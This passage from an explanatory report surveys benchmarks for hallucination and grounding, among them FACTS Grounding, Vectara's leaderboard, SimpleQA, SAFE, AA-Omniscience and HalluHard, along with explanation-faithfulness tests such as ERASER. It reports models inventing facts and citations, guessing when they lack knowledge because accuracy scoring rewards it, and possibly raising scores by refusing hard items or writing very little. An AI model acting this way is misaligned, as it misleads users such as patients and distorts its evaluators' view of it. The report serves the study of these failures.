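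A tester can check any scorer for these faults with a few dozen pairs of sentences. Changing "three" to "two" in a sentence copied from the source should lower the score sharply, and rewording the sentence without changing its meaning should barely affect the score. These are the earlier equivariance and invariance tests, applied to the scorer.

### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding, which Google researchers run with the data-science platform Kaggle, uses judge models to test whether responses agree with long documents. People wrote its 1,719 requests, each paired with a web document, in fields such as finance, law and medicine. The documents average 2,500 tokens and run up to 32,000. Every prompt includes an instruction to use only the document. Kaggle runs all the evaluations, and half of the prompts stay private.

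A response counts as accurate only if the document supports every claim in it that needs support. This rule is strict in the same way as SummaC's minimum, and it penalises long answers. If a model gets 99% of its claims right and its errors are independent, an answer with 30 claims has only a 74% chance of passing ($0.99^{30}$), so a model can score 74% while making very few false claims.

Strict scoring also rewards vague answers. If a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, a model could reply that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. This answer agrees with the document but doesn't help the user. Judges therefore also decide whether each response properly addresses the request, and a response they find ineligible counts as inaccurate. In the first version of the benchmark, this lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place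 to second.

That filter was probably quite lenient. On 450 labelled responses, the three judges appear to have missed between 63% and 81% of the ineligible ones. This assumes that ineligible responses were the cases the judges were meant to detect, as the small number of disqualifications suggests. A response was also disqualified only if all three judges agreed, a rule Jacovi and colleagues chose to keep the focus on grounding and remove only the worst answers.

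Using several judges limits the effect of any one judge's bias. Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. Judges also differ in severity. On the public prompts, before any disqualification, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 91.4% with Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge and 82.0% with GPT-4o.

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, kept the prompts for version 2 but replaced the three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. They compared both with human labels on 320 responses. Their published rates imply these counts:

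| | Grounded, according to people (252) | Not grounded, according to people (68) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash passed | 210 | 35 |
| GPT-5 passed | 183 | 22 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half of the ungrounded responses. GPT-5 missed a third of them, but it also rejected 27% of the good ones. A judge that simply passed everything would have agreed with people 79% of the time, more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash (76%) or GPT-5 (72%). This is why Cheng and colleagues selected judges by macro-$F_1$, which gives the two classes equal weight:

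$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},\qquad \text{macro-}F_1=\frac{F_1^{+}+F_1^{-}}{2}.$$

For each class, $TP$ is the number of members the judge identifies, $FP$ is the number of non-members it wrongly puts in the class, and $FN$ is the number of members it misses. The judge that passes everything gets 44%, because its $F_1$ for the ungrounded class is zero. The two selected judges each get about 65%, which is better but still weak.

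The judges' errors also shift the scores. People passed 79% of the 320 responses, while the two judges passed 70% on average. Without the correction described in a later section, a score of 70% does not prove that the model invents something in three answers out of ten.

In the December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro led on grounding with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). The last three are too close to separate, because each score has a margin of about two points either way. Two of them come from models that also served as judges. Newer models did not always score higher than their predecessors. GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, almost 20 points below GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro fell behind its predecessor even though it led the wider FACTS suite, which also tests memory, web search and questions about images. By 25 March 2026, GPT-5.2 led the grounding test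 with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Developers have since released stronger models.

### Vectara's hallucination leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, has run a leaderboard for summaries since 2023. Each model summarises a set of articles, and Vectara's own detector, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, meaning it contains content that the article does not support. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5.

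By late 2025, the leading models had similar scores, so Vectara replaced its 1,000 articles with more than 7,700 harder ones. The new articles range from news stories to technical manuals, and some are as long as 32,000 tokens. Hallucination rates rose for most models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then just released, had 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10%. These results date from the launch of the new dataset, and developers have since replaced the models.

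The rate excludes articles that a model declines to summarise, so a model could improve its rate by refusing the hardest ones. Vectara therefore publishes an answer rate beside it, and its chart of the best 25 models includes only those that answered at least 95% of the time. It also reports average summary length, which helps identify models that avoid errors by writing very little.

The company has a commercial interest in the results. It sells HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinations, and its announcement of the new leaderboard ends by offering both to readers. That does not make the numbers wrong, but outsiders can't easily check them, because the articles are secret and the announcement gives no figures for how well HHEM agrees with people. Vectara's researchers have acknowledged limits in current detectors. Tamber, Bao and colleagues, in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with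 Evolving Leaderboards*, describe FaithJudge, a judge model that sees examples annotated by people before it gives a verdict. ("RAG" is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents that a search has found.)

A hallucination rate means little apart from the test that produced it. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports a rate of 11.94% for GPT-4.1, while the same model failed 54.4% of the prompts on FACTS Grounding. The two tests differ in their documents, requests, judges and treatment of evasive answers, so neither figure is GPT-4.1's general hallucination rate.

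### True statements that the source does not contain

Scorers that check text only against its source count true information as an error if the source doesn't contain it. For example, they would count "2016" as an error in the summaries of the London mayoral election, even though the year is correct.

Whether human or model summaries score higher can depend on whether the tester allows outside evidence. Tam and colleagues reported in 2023 that summaries by language models were more factually consistent than those written by people. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) found the opposite with four scorers that check atomic claims against outside knowledge. It also calls this factual consistency, but this report calls it factuality. The paper's explanation is that human writers more often add context on purpose, while models more often make things up, so a check against the source alone penalises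 people more. No scorer can observe a writer's purpose, but the effect of allowing outside evidence doesn't depend on it.

It is fairest to count true claims that are missing from the source as errors when the instructions forbid them, as in FACTS Grounding and Vectara's test, because a model that adds them has failed at the task. Without that instruction, a tester should at least separate claims that contradict the source from claims that go beyond it, then check whether the latter are true. That check requires outside evidence, as in factuality benchmarks such as HalluHard.

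### Inference and sources that are wrong

Some statements go beyond the source's words but follow from them. "At most 600 mg a day" can be calculated from the limit and the strength of the tablets. "Safe with alcohol" doesn't follow from a leaflet that never mentions alcohol, though a model might wrongly infer it. Other cases fall in between because they need some medical knowledge, such as telling dialysis patients to ask a doctor because the leaflet says so of people with kidney disease.

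Both leaderboards mostly avoid the issue. Vectara's prompt includes the instruction "Do not infer", and FACTS Grounding avoids requests that need mathematics, complex reasoning or expertise. This makes scoring easier, but the results provide little evidence about performance on tasks whose purpose is to draw conclusions. Several reasoning models did poorly on Vectara's test, perhaps partly because they draw conclusions despite the prompt, but Vectara has not tested this. A designer who wants to allow inference has to give annotators and judges the same written rule, for example that arithmetic and synonyms are acceptable but medical knowledge is not.

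A source can also be wrong. Jacovi and colleagues require a model to leave out external knowledge even if it conflicts with the document. Under that rule, a model summarising the outdated leaflet must repeat the limit of three tablets, and fails if it adds "the regulator has since cut this to two". The rule suits a test of whether a model can stick to a document. But for patients the addition is the most valuable sentence in the summary, so a team that deploys such a model also needs a test that rewards pointing out the conflict.

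### When annotators disagree

People often disagree about whether a source supports a claim, even when the claim is a single fact. *DocScope*'s annotators had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, which measures agreement among any number of raters and corrects for chance. The judge models' kappas against the human gold standard were higher, at 0.77 and above, but the two statistics are not directly comparable. A gold standard that combines several people's labels is also more consistent than any one person's labels, so a judge can match it well even when individual annotators disagree on the hard cases.

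*Averaging Bias* (2026) argues that labels for whole summaries do not reliably show whether individual sentences agree with the source. An annotator who goes by the general impression might pass a summary with nine accurate sentences and one that gives the wrong dose. The benchmark would then count a scorer as wrong for correctly flagging the dose.

The study used judge models to label each sentence and checked their labels against an annotator's on 492 sentences from 100 summaries. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection, and Llama 3.1-8B on up to 29%. These rates were low enough for the study to detect a pattern across many summaries, as it intended, but they are more of a concern when judging a single summary. If errors are independent, a judge that labels 90% of sentences correctly will label all five sentences of a typical summary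 correctly only 59% of the time.

Designers can reduce disagreement by having annotators label individual sentences or claims and by adding categories for doubtful and harmless additions. Some disagreement will remain because people differ on what counts as inference and what counts as invention. If designers publish every annotator's label instead of only the majority verdict, users can see which errors all the annotators marked and which only some did.

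## Testing whether answers are true and whether the model admits ignorance

A patient may ask a chatbot how many tablets are safe without giving it the leaflet. To mark the reply, a tester has to establish the true answer independently and decide how to score "I don't know". Factuality benchmarks differ mainly in how they make the truth easy to check and how they treat abstention.

### Short questions with one right answer

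TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans released in 2021, has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. For part of the set, they tried questions on GPT-3 and discarded most of those it reliably answered correctly. A reply counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" passed. They scored informativeness separately to identify models that said nothing useful. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful, probably because they had learned the misconceptions more thoroughly.

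TruthfulQA is now of little use for comparing new models. The questions have been public for five years, so most training data probably contains them. Many later testers used the multiple-choice version because it is easy to score, but Turner and Kurzeja showed in 2025 that a few simple rules could pick the right option almost 80% of the time without using the question. The benchmark also covers a narrow kind of falsehood, the popular myth, so a model that has learned to contradict such myths can do well and still invent a drug dose.

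OpenAI's SimpleQA asks for plain facts instead. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) describes its 4,326 short questions, on subjects from history to television. Each has one answer that should not change over time, and a judge model marks replies as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Older trivia collections such as TriviaQA were saturated by then, but GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50% on SimpleQA. With so many questions, the standard error is only about 0.7 percentage points for a model that gets 40% right. The designers acknowledge that SimpleQA does not show whether a model that does well on short answers is also accurate in long ones.

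Some of SimpleQA's stored answers were wrong, and the mix of questions was skewed. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) therefore filtered and corrected the set, kept 1,000 questions and improved the judge's instructions. Scores on the smaller set are less precise, with the standard error in the same example rising to about 1.5 points.

Both versions are useful only for models that answer from memory. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-5 reached 95.1% on the original SimpleQA with reasoning and web search. An estimated 3% of the benchmark's items are faulty, so that score is close to the maximum. SimpleQA Verified forbids tools for this reason. Developers can still use it to learn something about what a model has stored, but the patient's chatbot probably does search, and its accuracy then depends at least as much on what it finds and how it reads it as on what it has stored.

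### Long answers, one claim at a time

If the patient asks for everything worth knowing about the drug, the reply may contain dozens of claims. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits each response into atomic claims and reports the average share that a reference source supports. If response $r$ contains $S_r$ supported and $N_r$ unsupported claims, and $R$ is the set of responses in which the model did not decline, then

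$$\text{FActScore}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\frac{S_r}{S_r+N_r}.$$

Min and colleagues asked language models for biographies and checked them against Wikipedia. The 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58%. The score measures agreement with Wikipedia, so a true claim that Wikipedia leaves out lowers it. As on Vectara's leaderboard, a model can raise its score by writing very little or by declining the hardest subjects.

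SAFE, from 2024, replaced Wikipedia with a web search and added a reward for saying enough. A language model cuts the response into claims and rewrites each so that it makes sense on its own. For every claim, it writes a search query, reads the short snippets that Google returns, and uses them to write the next query. After five searches it decides whether the results support the claim. The accompanying score, F1@K, combines precision, the share of claims that are supported, with a form of recall:

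$$P=\frac{S}{S+N},\qquad R_K=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}.$$

$K$ is the number of supported claims that the tester thinks a full answer needs. If no claim is supported, the score is zero. Suppose an answer has 30 supported and 10 unsupported claims and $K$ is 64. Precision is 30/40 = 0.75, recall is 30/64 = 0.47, and $F_1@64$ is 0.58. The table compares that answer with a shorter and a longer one:

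| Answer | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | F1 at K = 64 | F1 at K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Medium | 30 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Long | 64 | 40 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

With $K=64$, the long answer scores higher although it contains 40 unsupported claims. With $K=10$, the short answer scores higher. The tester cannot determine from the answers which value of $K$ is right. A student collecting material for an essay may prefer the long answer, but the short one is clearly better for a patient. A benchmark that publishes F1@K for a single $K$ therefore favors one of these uses over the other.

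SAFE can also misjudge claims because it reads only snippets. Fan and colleagues point out that the evidence may be in a table, a footnote or a later page, in which case SAFE marks a true claim as unsupported. An ambiguous snippet can make a false claim look supported. The method works well for facts that encyclopedias cover, and the leading models now make few errors on such facts. In a chart OpenAI published, the lowest error rates with web browsing on were between 0.6% and 1.0% on LongFact, the question set released with SAFE, and on FActScore's biographies. Differences between rates this low are hard to separate from the checker's own mistakes.

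### Why accuracy rewards guessing

FActScore leaves refusals out, and TruthfulQA counts them as truthful, but most benchmarks give them zero, the same as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this scoring helps hallucinations persist. If a model has probability $p$ of being right, answering scores $p$ points on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is better even when $p$ is tiny. One of their examples is Adam Kalai's birthday. They told DeepSeek-V3 to reply only if it knew the date, and in three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. A random guess would be right about once in 365 times, so under plain accuracy it still scores higher on average than "I don't know".

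"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench. Nine give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a judge model rates replies from 1 to 10 under guidelines that may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. The paper argues that a separate hallucination test can do little to discourage guessing if developers choose models mainly by their other scores.

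The remedy is to take points off for wrong answers. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, a wrong one lose $\lambda$ points and an abstention earn 0. The expected score from answering is

$$p-\lambda(1-p),$$

which is positive only if $p>\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. A tester who wants the model to answer only when it is more than $t$ confident sets $\lambda/(1+\lambda)=t$ and solves for the penalty:

$$\lambda=\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

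At a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point, which cancels one right answer. The penalty rises to three points at 75% and nine at 90%. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. A threshold of $t=0$ gives plain accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues want the question to state the threshold and the penalty, as several school and university entrance exams have done. Otherwise a model has to guess how cautious to be, and no model can score best under every unstated penalty unless it is always right. Stating the threshold also lets testers check what they call behavioural calibration, by running the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the results. A well-calibrated model should abstain more as the threshold rises, and at a threshold of 75%, more than three quarters of the answers it gives should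 be right.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post that accompanied the paper, compares two small models on SimpleQA. The first three columns of figures below are its percentages, and the others apply the penalty, in points per 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at t = 0 | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |
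| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |

The older o4-mini leads by two points on an accuracy leaderboard, but it also gives 49 more wrong answers per 100 questions. If each wrong answer subtracts $\lambda$ points, the two models tie when $22-26\lambda=24-75\lambda$, so $\lambda=2/49$. A buyer should therefore prefer o4-mini only if a wrong answer does less than about a twenty-fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. That might be true for someone who brainstorms quiz questions and checks each one, but it is hard to imagine for anyone who asks about medicine.

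Both models have negative scores at a threshold of 50%, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would score higher. Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5-thinking-mini attempted 48 and got 22 right, which is 46% of its attempts and just short of the threshold. But SimpleQA's prompts do not mention any penalty. If they had stated the threshold, either model might have abstained more, which would change the scores in the last two columns.

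A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in May 2026. It calls tests that state their penalties "open-rubric" evaluations, and proposes making open-rubric variants of benchmarks that already dominate leaderboards, because tests devoted to hallucination rarely appear there.

### Objections to penalising wrong answers

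Any penalty requires someone to choose a threshold. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer does, which varies with the problem, the application and the user. They consider this impractical for a general benchmark, and accept thresholds that are "somewhat arbitrary or even random" as long as the model is told what they are. This is fair to the models, but a leaderboard reader sees a ranking at one threshold and may need another. Publishing the shares of right, wrong and abstained answers mostly solves this problem, because readers can then apply their own penalty, as in the table above.

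Three categories are also too few. A reply such as "probably three a day, but check with a pharmacist" is neither a confident assertion nor a refusal, and it may be the most useful answer a model could give, but a scorer has to assign it to one of the three. The categories also ignore the size of an error. A historical date that is wrong by a day counts the same as one that is wrong by a century, and a long biography with one false claim counts the same as one with ten. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call their scheme a "false trichotomy" that is at least better than a false dichotomy.

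When the prompt states a penalty for wrong answers, the score partly measures how well the model follows instructions. A model may have a good sense of how likely it is to be right but fail to work out how confident it should be before answering if a mistake loses nine points. The behavioural test can't separate these two skills unless the tester also asks the model for its confidence directly.

The most serious gap is in the causal claim. The algebra proves that accuracy rewards guessing, but it does not show how much of the guessing in current models comes from that reward, or how much would stop if leaderboards changed their rules. Kalai and colleagues also argue that models make things up before anyone optimises them for benchmarks, because training on text leads to errors about facts that follow no pattern. OpenAI argues in its post that hallucinations are nevertheless avoidable because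 a model can always abstain. That is true, but a program that abstains on every question avoids them too. Users need to know how many correct answers a model gives up to avoid a given number of wrong ones, and only a test that reports both can show this.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests and ranks models, launched a benchmark with a built-in penalty in November 2025 and released a subset of the questions for others to run. Models answer factual questions from several professional and academic fields without searching the web. Let $c$ be the share a model gets right, $w$ the share it gets wrong and $a$ the rest, which it declines or answers only in part. The benchmark's two main measures are

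$$\text{Index}=100\,(c-w),\qquad H=\frac{w}{w+a}=\frac{w}{1-c}.$$

The index runs from −100 to 100 and subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so it corresponds to a threshold of 50%. The hallucination rate, $H$, is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to get right, not among all its answers. It therefore measures how the model responds when it lacks the correct answer.

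These invented results show how far the two measures can diverge:

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 4 | 76 | 16 | 5% |
| B | 60 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 100% |
| C | 50 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 40% |
| C, after further training | 70 | 20 | 10 | 50 | 67% |

Model A answers few questions correctly but abstains on nearly all the rest. Model B never abstains, so it has the worst possible hallucination rate, but it still scores higher than A on the index because it answers many more questions correctly. After further training, Model C correctly answers 20 out of every 100 questions that it used to decline. It makes no new mistakes, yet its hallucination rate rises from 40% to 67%, because the rate is the share of wrong answers among wrong answers and abstentions combined, and there are now fewer abstentions. A rising hallucination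 rate therefore does not prove that a model has become less reliable.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that Grok 4 and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had the best accuracy when the benchmark launched, 39% each. Their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, so Grok 4 got about 39% of all questions wrong and GPT-5 about 49%, which puts their indices near 0 and −10. Only three frontier models had an index above zero. Claude 4.5 Haiku had lower accuracy but also a low hallucination rate. The paper suggests that such models may suit systems with access to tools, because a model that detects when it lacks an answer can pass the question to a search engine.

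Developers have since made large gains on the second measure. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists the lowest hallucination rates on version 1.1 of the test as 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+, with both Gemini models at their high setting. Argon therefore gave a wrong answer to about one in 25 of the questions it did not get right. The rate does not measure how much Argon knows, and it is only loosely comparable with the launch results because the test version changed. Artificial Analysis now calls the index the "Net Score".

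The company's overall Intelligence Index, a prominent ranking, now also gives a small weight to abstention. In version 5.0, as Sebastian Raschka describes it, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and the non-hallucination rate, which is one minus $H$, for 5%. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, but it carries over the oddity in the hallucination rate. Model C's extra knowledge would add 2 points to its overall score through accuracy and subtract 1.3 through the non-hallucination rate, even though the model gave no new wrong answers.

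### HalluHard and the problem of real sources with invented contents

Abstaining is easy on short questions because the whole reply is either an answer or a refusal. In a long conversation, a model can get the main point right but make up the details. HalluHard tests this with 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the model's first two replies, another language model writes a natural follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns. Each prompt includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

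The checker extracts claims that come with a citation, then checks whether the cited source exists and matches the details given, and whether it supports the claim. Unlike SAFE, it can open full web pages and PDFs, and it decides when it has enough evidence. It counts a claim as a hallucination if either check fails. Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper exists and the reference is correct, but the paper doesn't support the claim, because SimpleQA was designed to have answers that do not change over time.

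To limit costs, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each of the first three fields and sampled five claims from each reply, for at most 1,500 claims per field. They ran all 200 programming conversations and marked a whole reply as a hallucination if it installed, imported or called something that does not exist.

Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average hallucination rate, 30.2%. Without search its rate was 60.0%. GPT-5.2 with reasoning did better than Opus without search, at 53.8%, but improved less with it, to 38.2%. Developers have since released stronger models than these, so the figures show the position in early 2026. Results on the research questions show what search did and did not fix:

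| Model | Reference fails (%) | Source does not support the claim (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1 | 73.8 |
| The same with search | 6.4 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 |
| The same with search | 7.0 | 29.5 |

Search removed most of the false references but reduced unsupported claims much less, particularly with GPT-5.2, where about half the claims still went beyond their source. This is partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs that the models could not open from the links they found. The figures therefore depend on the search tool as well as the model, and a better tool might lower them. In some areas the rate rose with search, from 33.5% to 35.6% for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and from 25.7% to 29.0% for Opus on programming.

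A rate of 30% does not mean that 30% of the claims were false. For legal cases, the judge is instructed to check that every detail of a citation matches and to reject any claim that the source supports only in part. An accurate statement of the law therefore counts as a hallucination if its citation gives the wrong year. That error matters to a lawyer who has to find the case, but the statement of the law is still accurate. The average also mixes units, because the programming figure is a share of replies and the other three are shares of claims.

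The benchmark checks only claims that carry a citation, so a model can avoid part of the test by leaving its shakiest claims uncited. Fan and colleagues argue that sampling a fixed number of claims makes up for the lack of a recall measure. Sampling does keep a model that writes long answers from being judged on more claims than one that writes short answers. But five safe, obvious claims still score better than five specific, useful ones, a weakness that F1@K was meant to correct.

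In the fields where models cited sources, hallucination rates rose over the three turns of the conversation. Depending on the model, between about 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first reply came up again later, which suggests that models build on their own earlier mistakes. In programming the rate fell, probably because the follow-up questions narrowed from building something to fixing one function. More reasoning did not reliably lower hallucination rates. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's rate dropped from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% with a little, rose to 33.5% at the medium setting and fell to 25.7% at the highest. Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% throughout.

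Fan and colleagues also ran a separate test of when models abstain, with 350 short questions. Some asked about paintings and papers that do not exist, and others about real but obscure ones, such as a paper with six citations. Models tended to decline to answer questions about the invented items and make up answers about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues' explanation is that obscure items, unlike invented ones, have left some trace in the training data, which is enough to make a model guess. This fits a result of Kalai and colleagues, who show under simplifying assumptions that if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, a model with no further training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

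Designers often test whether a model admits ignorance by asking about invented names, because the right response is then certain. This evidence suggests that such tests overstate how readily models admit ignorance. In medicine, for example, a model might refuse to discuss a fictitious drug but confidently give the dose of a rare one. Fan and colleagues also found that models abstained far more often on these short questions than in long replies, so a low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience may not carry over to a long conversation about treatment.

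### Asking the same questions every day

The benchmarks described so far use fixed questions with fixed answers, and testers usually run them once. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, instead asks chatbots the same questions every day. *A benchmark for AI to build trust* sets out its five criteria: factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency over time and across wordings, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions. The first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, came out in October 2026 and covers 22 questions over ten weeks. People marked the replies by hand.

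The chatbots were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the findings. Many of the replies were accurate, and none of the chatbots repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive political questions. Most errors concerned facts that had changed. On 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Some replies gave an asylum support payment as £8.86 a week, but it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. Others presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations.

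Some answers changed from day to day when the facts had not. Several chatbots gave different years for England's last major football trophy. On some days they correctly answered 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, and on others they answered 2022. A tester who asked only once could have marked the same chatbot right or wrong depending on the date. With only 22 questions, one such change moves a chatbot's accuracy by 4.5 percentage points.

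Another error shows why a checker needs to look beyond the final answer. On 4 August, Gemini gave the number of migrants who arrived by small boat in the first half of 2026 as 12,210. According to TRT Haber, Full Fact found that Gemini had taken the total of 14,526 up to 1 August and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July. The subtraction is correct, but the result includes the arrivals on 1 August. SAFE might well have marked the claim as unsupported, but it would not have shown where the number came from. A user would have had no reason to doubt such an exact figure.

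Consistency over time is harder to interpret than consistency across paraphrases. A reply can change because of randomness in the model, because the search engine returned different pages, because the developer updated the product or because the world changed. Only a change in the world is a good reason for a different reply. A chatbot that named Starmer every day from July to September would score perfectly on consistency while being wrong throughout, so Full Fact also needs its timeliness criterion. In robustness terms, the football question tests invariance and the prime minister question tests equivariance.

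Full Fact asked only 22 questions, chosen for their public importance, so its results cannot be used to estimate how often chatbots are wrong in general. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* describes a study by the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, which used more than 22,000 prompts and also found that chatbots rarely admitted to not knowing. Marking that many answers by hand every day is impractical. A tester could run the large set once to estimate the error rate, then repeat a small sample daily and publish, for each question, the share of days on which the answer was right.

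## Testing methods that explain a model's predictions

Most interpretability benchmarks evaluate explanations of a model's answers, while tests of robustness and factuality evaluate the answers themselves. In the benchmarks discussed here, a separate method produces the explanation, unlike a chain of thought, which the model writes itself. The method typically gives each word of the input an importance score and highlights the top few. The benchmark's score depends on both the model and the method, so it does not rank models the way accuracy does.

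Shen, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu compared four Chinese models using two explanation methods in *An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022). One method uses attention weights as the importance scores. The other, integrated gradients, adds up how sensitive the output is to each word as the input changes in small steps from a blank text to the real one. On sentences that test general knowledge, the explanations for Baidu's ERNIE-large had the best faithfulness score of the four models with attention (0.76) and the worst with integrated gradients (0.51). Such results can help someone choose a method for a particular model. Ranking the models requires choosing one method first, and a different method might reverse the ranking.

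### Faithful or only convincing

Mistaking a plausible explanation for a faithful one is most dangerous when someone acts on it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the reason given for it. A convincing but unfaithful reason may be the worst possible outcome, because the judge would be relying on something the program did not use to make its prediction.

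Jacovi and Goldberg reject both human ratings and human-marked rationales as tests of faithfulness. A method should explain wrong predictions as well as right ones, but annotators mark the text that supports the right answer. If a classifier wrongly labels a leaflet as containing no warnings, the cause might be an unusual heading that no annotator would mark.

Testers therefore rely on indirect evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions behind it, without necessarily endorsing them. The first is that two models that make the same predictions must reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful. The second is that a model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs has reasoned similarly, so its explanations should also be similar. The third is that some words matter more than others and contribute independently, so deleting the important ones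 should change the prediction. Any of these can be false. For example, two models might both detect the kidney warning, one from its wording and the other from its bold type, so different explanations would be correct.

### ERASER and the deletion test

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain et al., 2019) brings together seven datasets in which people had marked the rationale for each answer. The tasks include classifying film reviews, checking claims against source texts, and determining from clinical trial reports whether a treatment had an effect. On the six datasets where the team measured agreement between annotators, Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.62 to 0.85.

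ERASER measures plausibility by overlap with the human rationale. Suppose an annotator marks eight words and a method highlights six, five of which the annotator also marked. The two selections cover nine different words, so their intersection over union is 5/9, or 0.56, which ERASER counts as a match because it is above 0.5. Precision is 5/6, recall is 5/8, and the token-level $F_1$ is 0.71. For methods that score every word, ERASER uses the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the words people marked score higher than the rest.

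To measure faithfulness, the tester deletes text and runs the model again. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability the model gives to its predicted class $j$ when it reads the full text $x$, and let $r$ be the rationale. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j,\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)_j-m(r)_j.$$

Suppose a classifier decides whether a leaflet tells some patients to see a doctor first. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 on the full leaflet, 0.30 without the kidney warning that the explanation highlighted, and 0.85 on the warning alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, so the prediction depended heavily on the warning. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, so the warning was nearly enough by itself. Despite its name, sufficiency is better when it is lower.

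Either score can be misleading. If the warning appears twice in the leaflet, deleting one copy might lower the probability only to 0.88, giving a comprehensiveness of 0.02 even if the model used that copy. A method can also get a perfect sufficiency score of zero by highlighting the whole leaflet. DeYoung and colleagues therefore control the length of the rationale. For methods that score every word, they average the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, and they report results for a random ranking as a comparison.

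The table shows results for one BERT-based model on film reviews. LIME, one of the methods, repeatedly deletes random words from a review and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the output.

| Method | Agreement with annotators | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
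| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed best with people, but deleting the words LIME picked affected the model's predictions most. The contrast was sharper on the clinical-trial reports, where attention scored 0.506 for agreement, against 0.014 for a random ranking. Yet deleting the words it highlighted made no difference to the predictions, with a comprehensiveness score of −0.002, no better than random. However, the model for that task was weak, and DeYoung and colleagues note that differences between rankings tend to be small when a model performs poorly.

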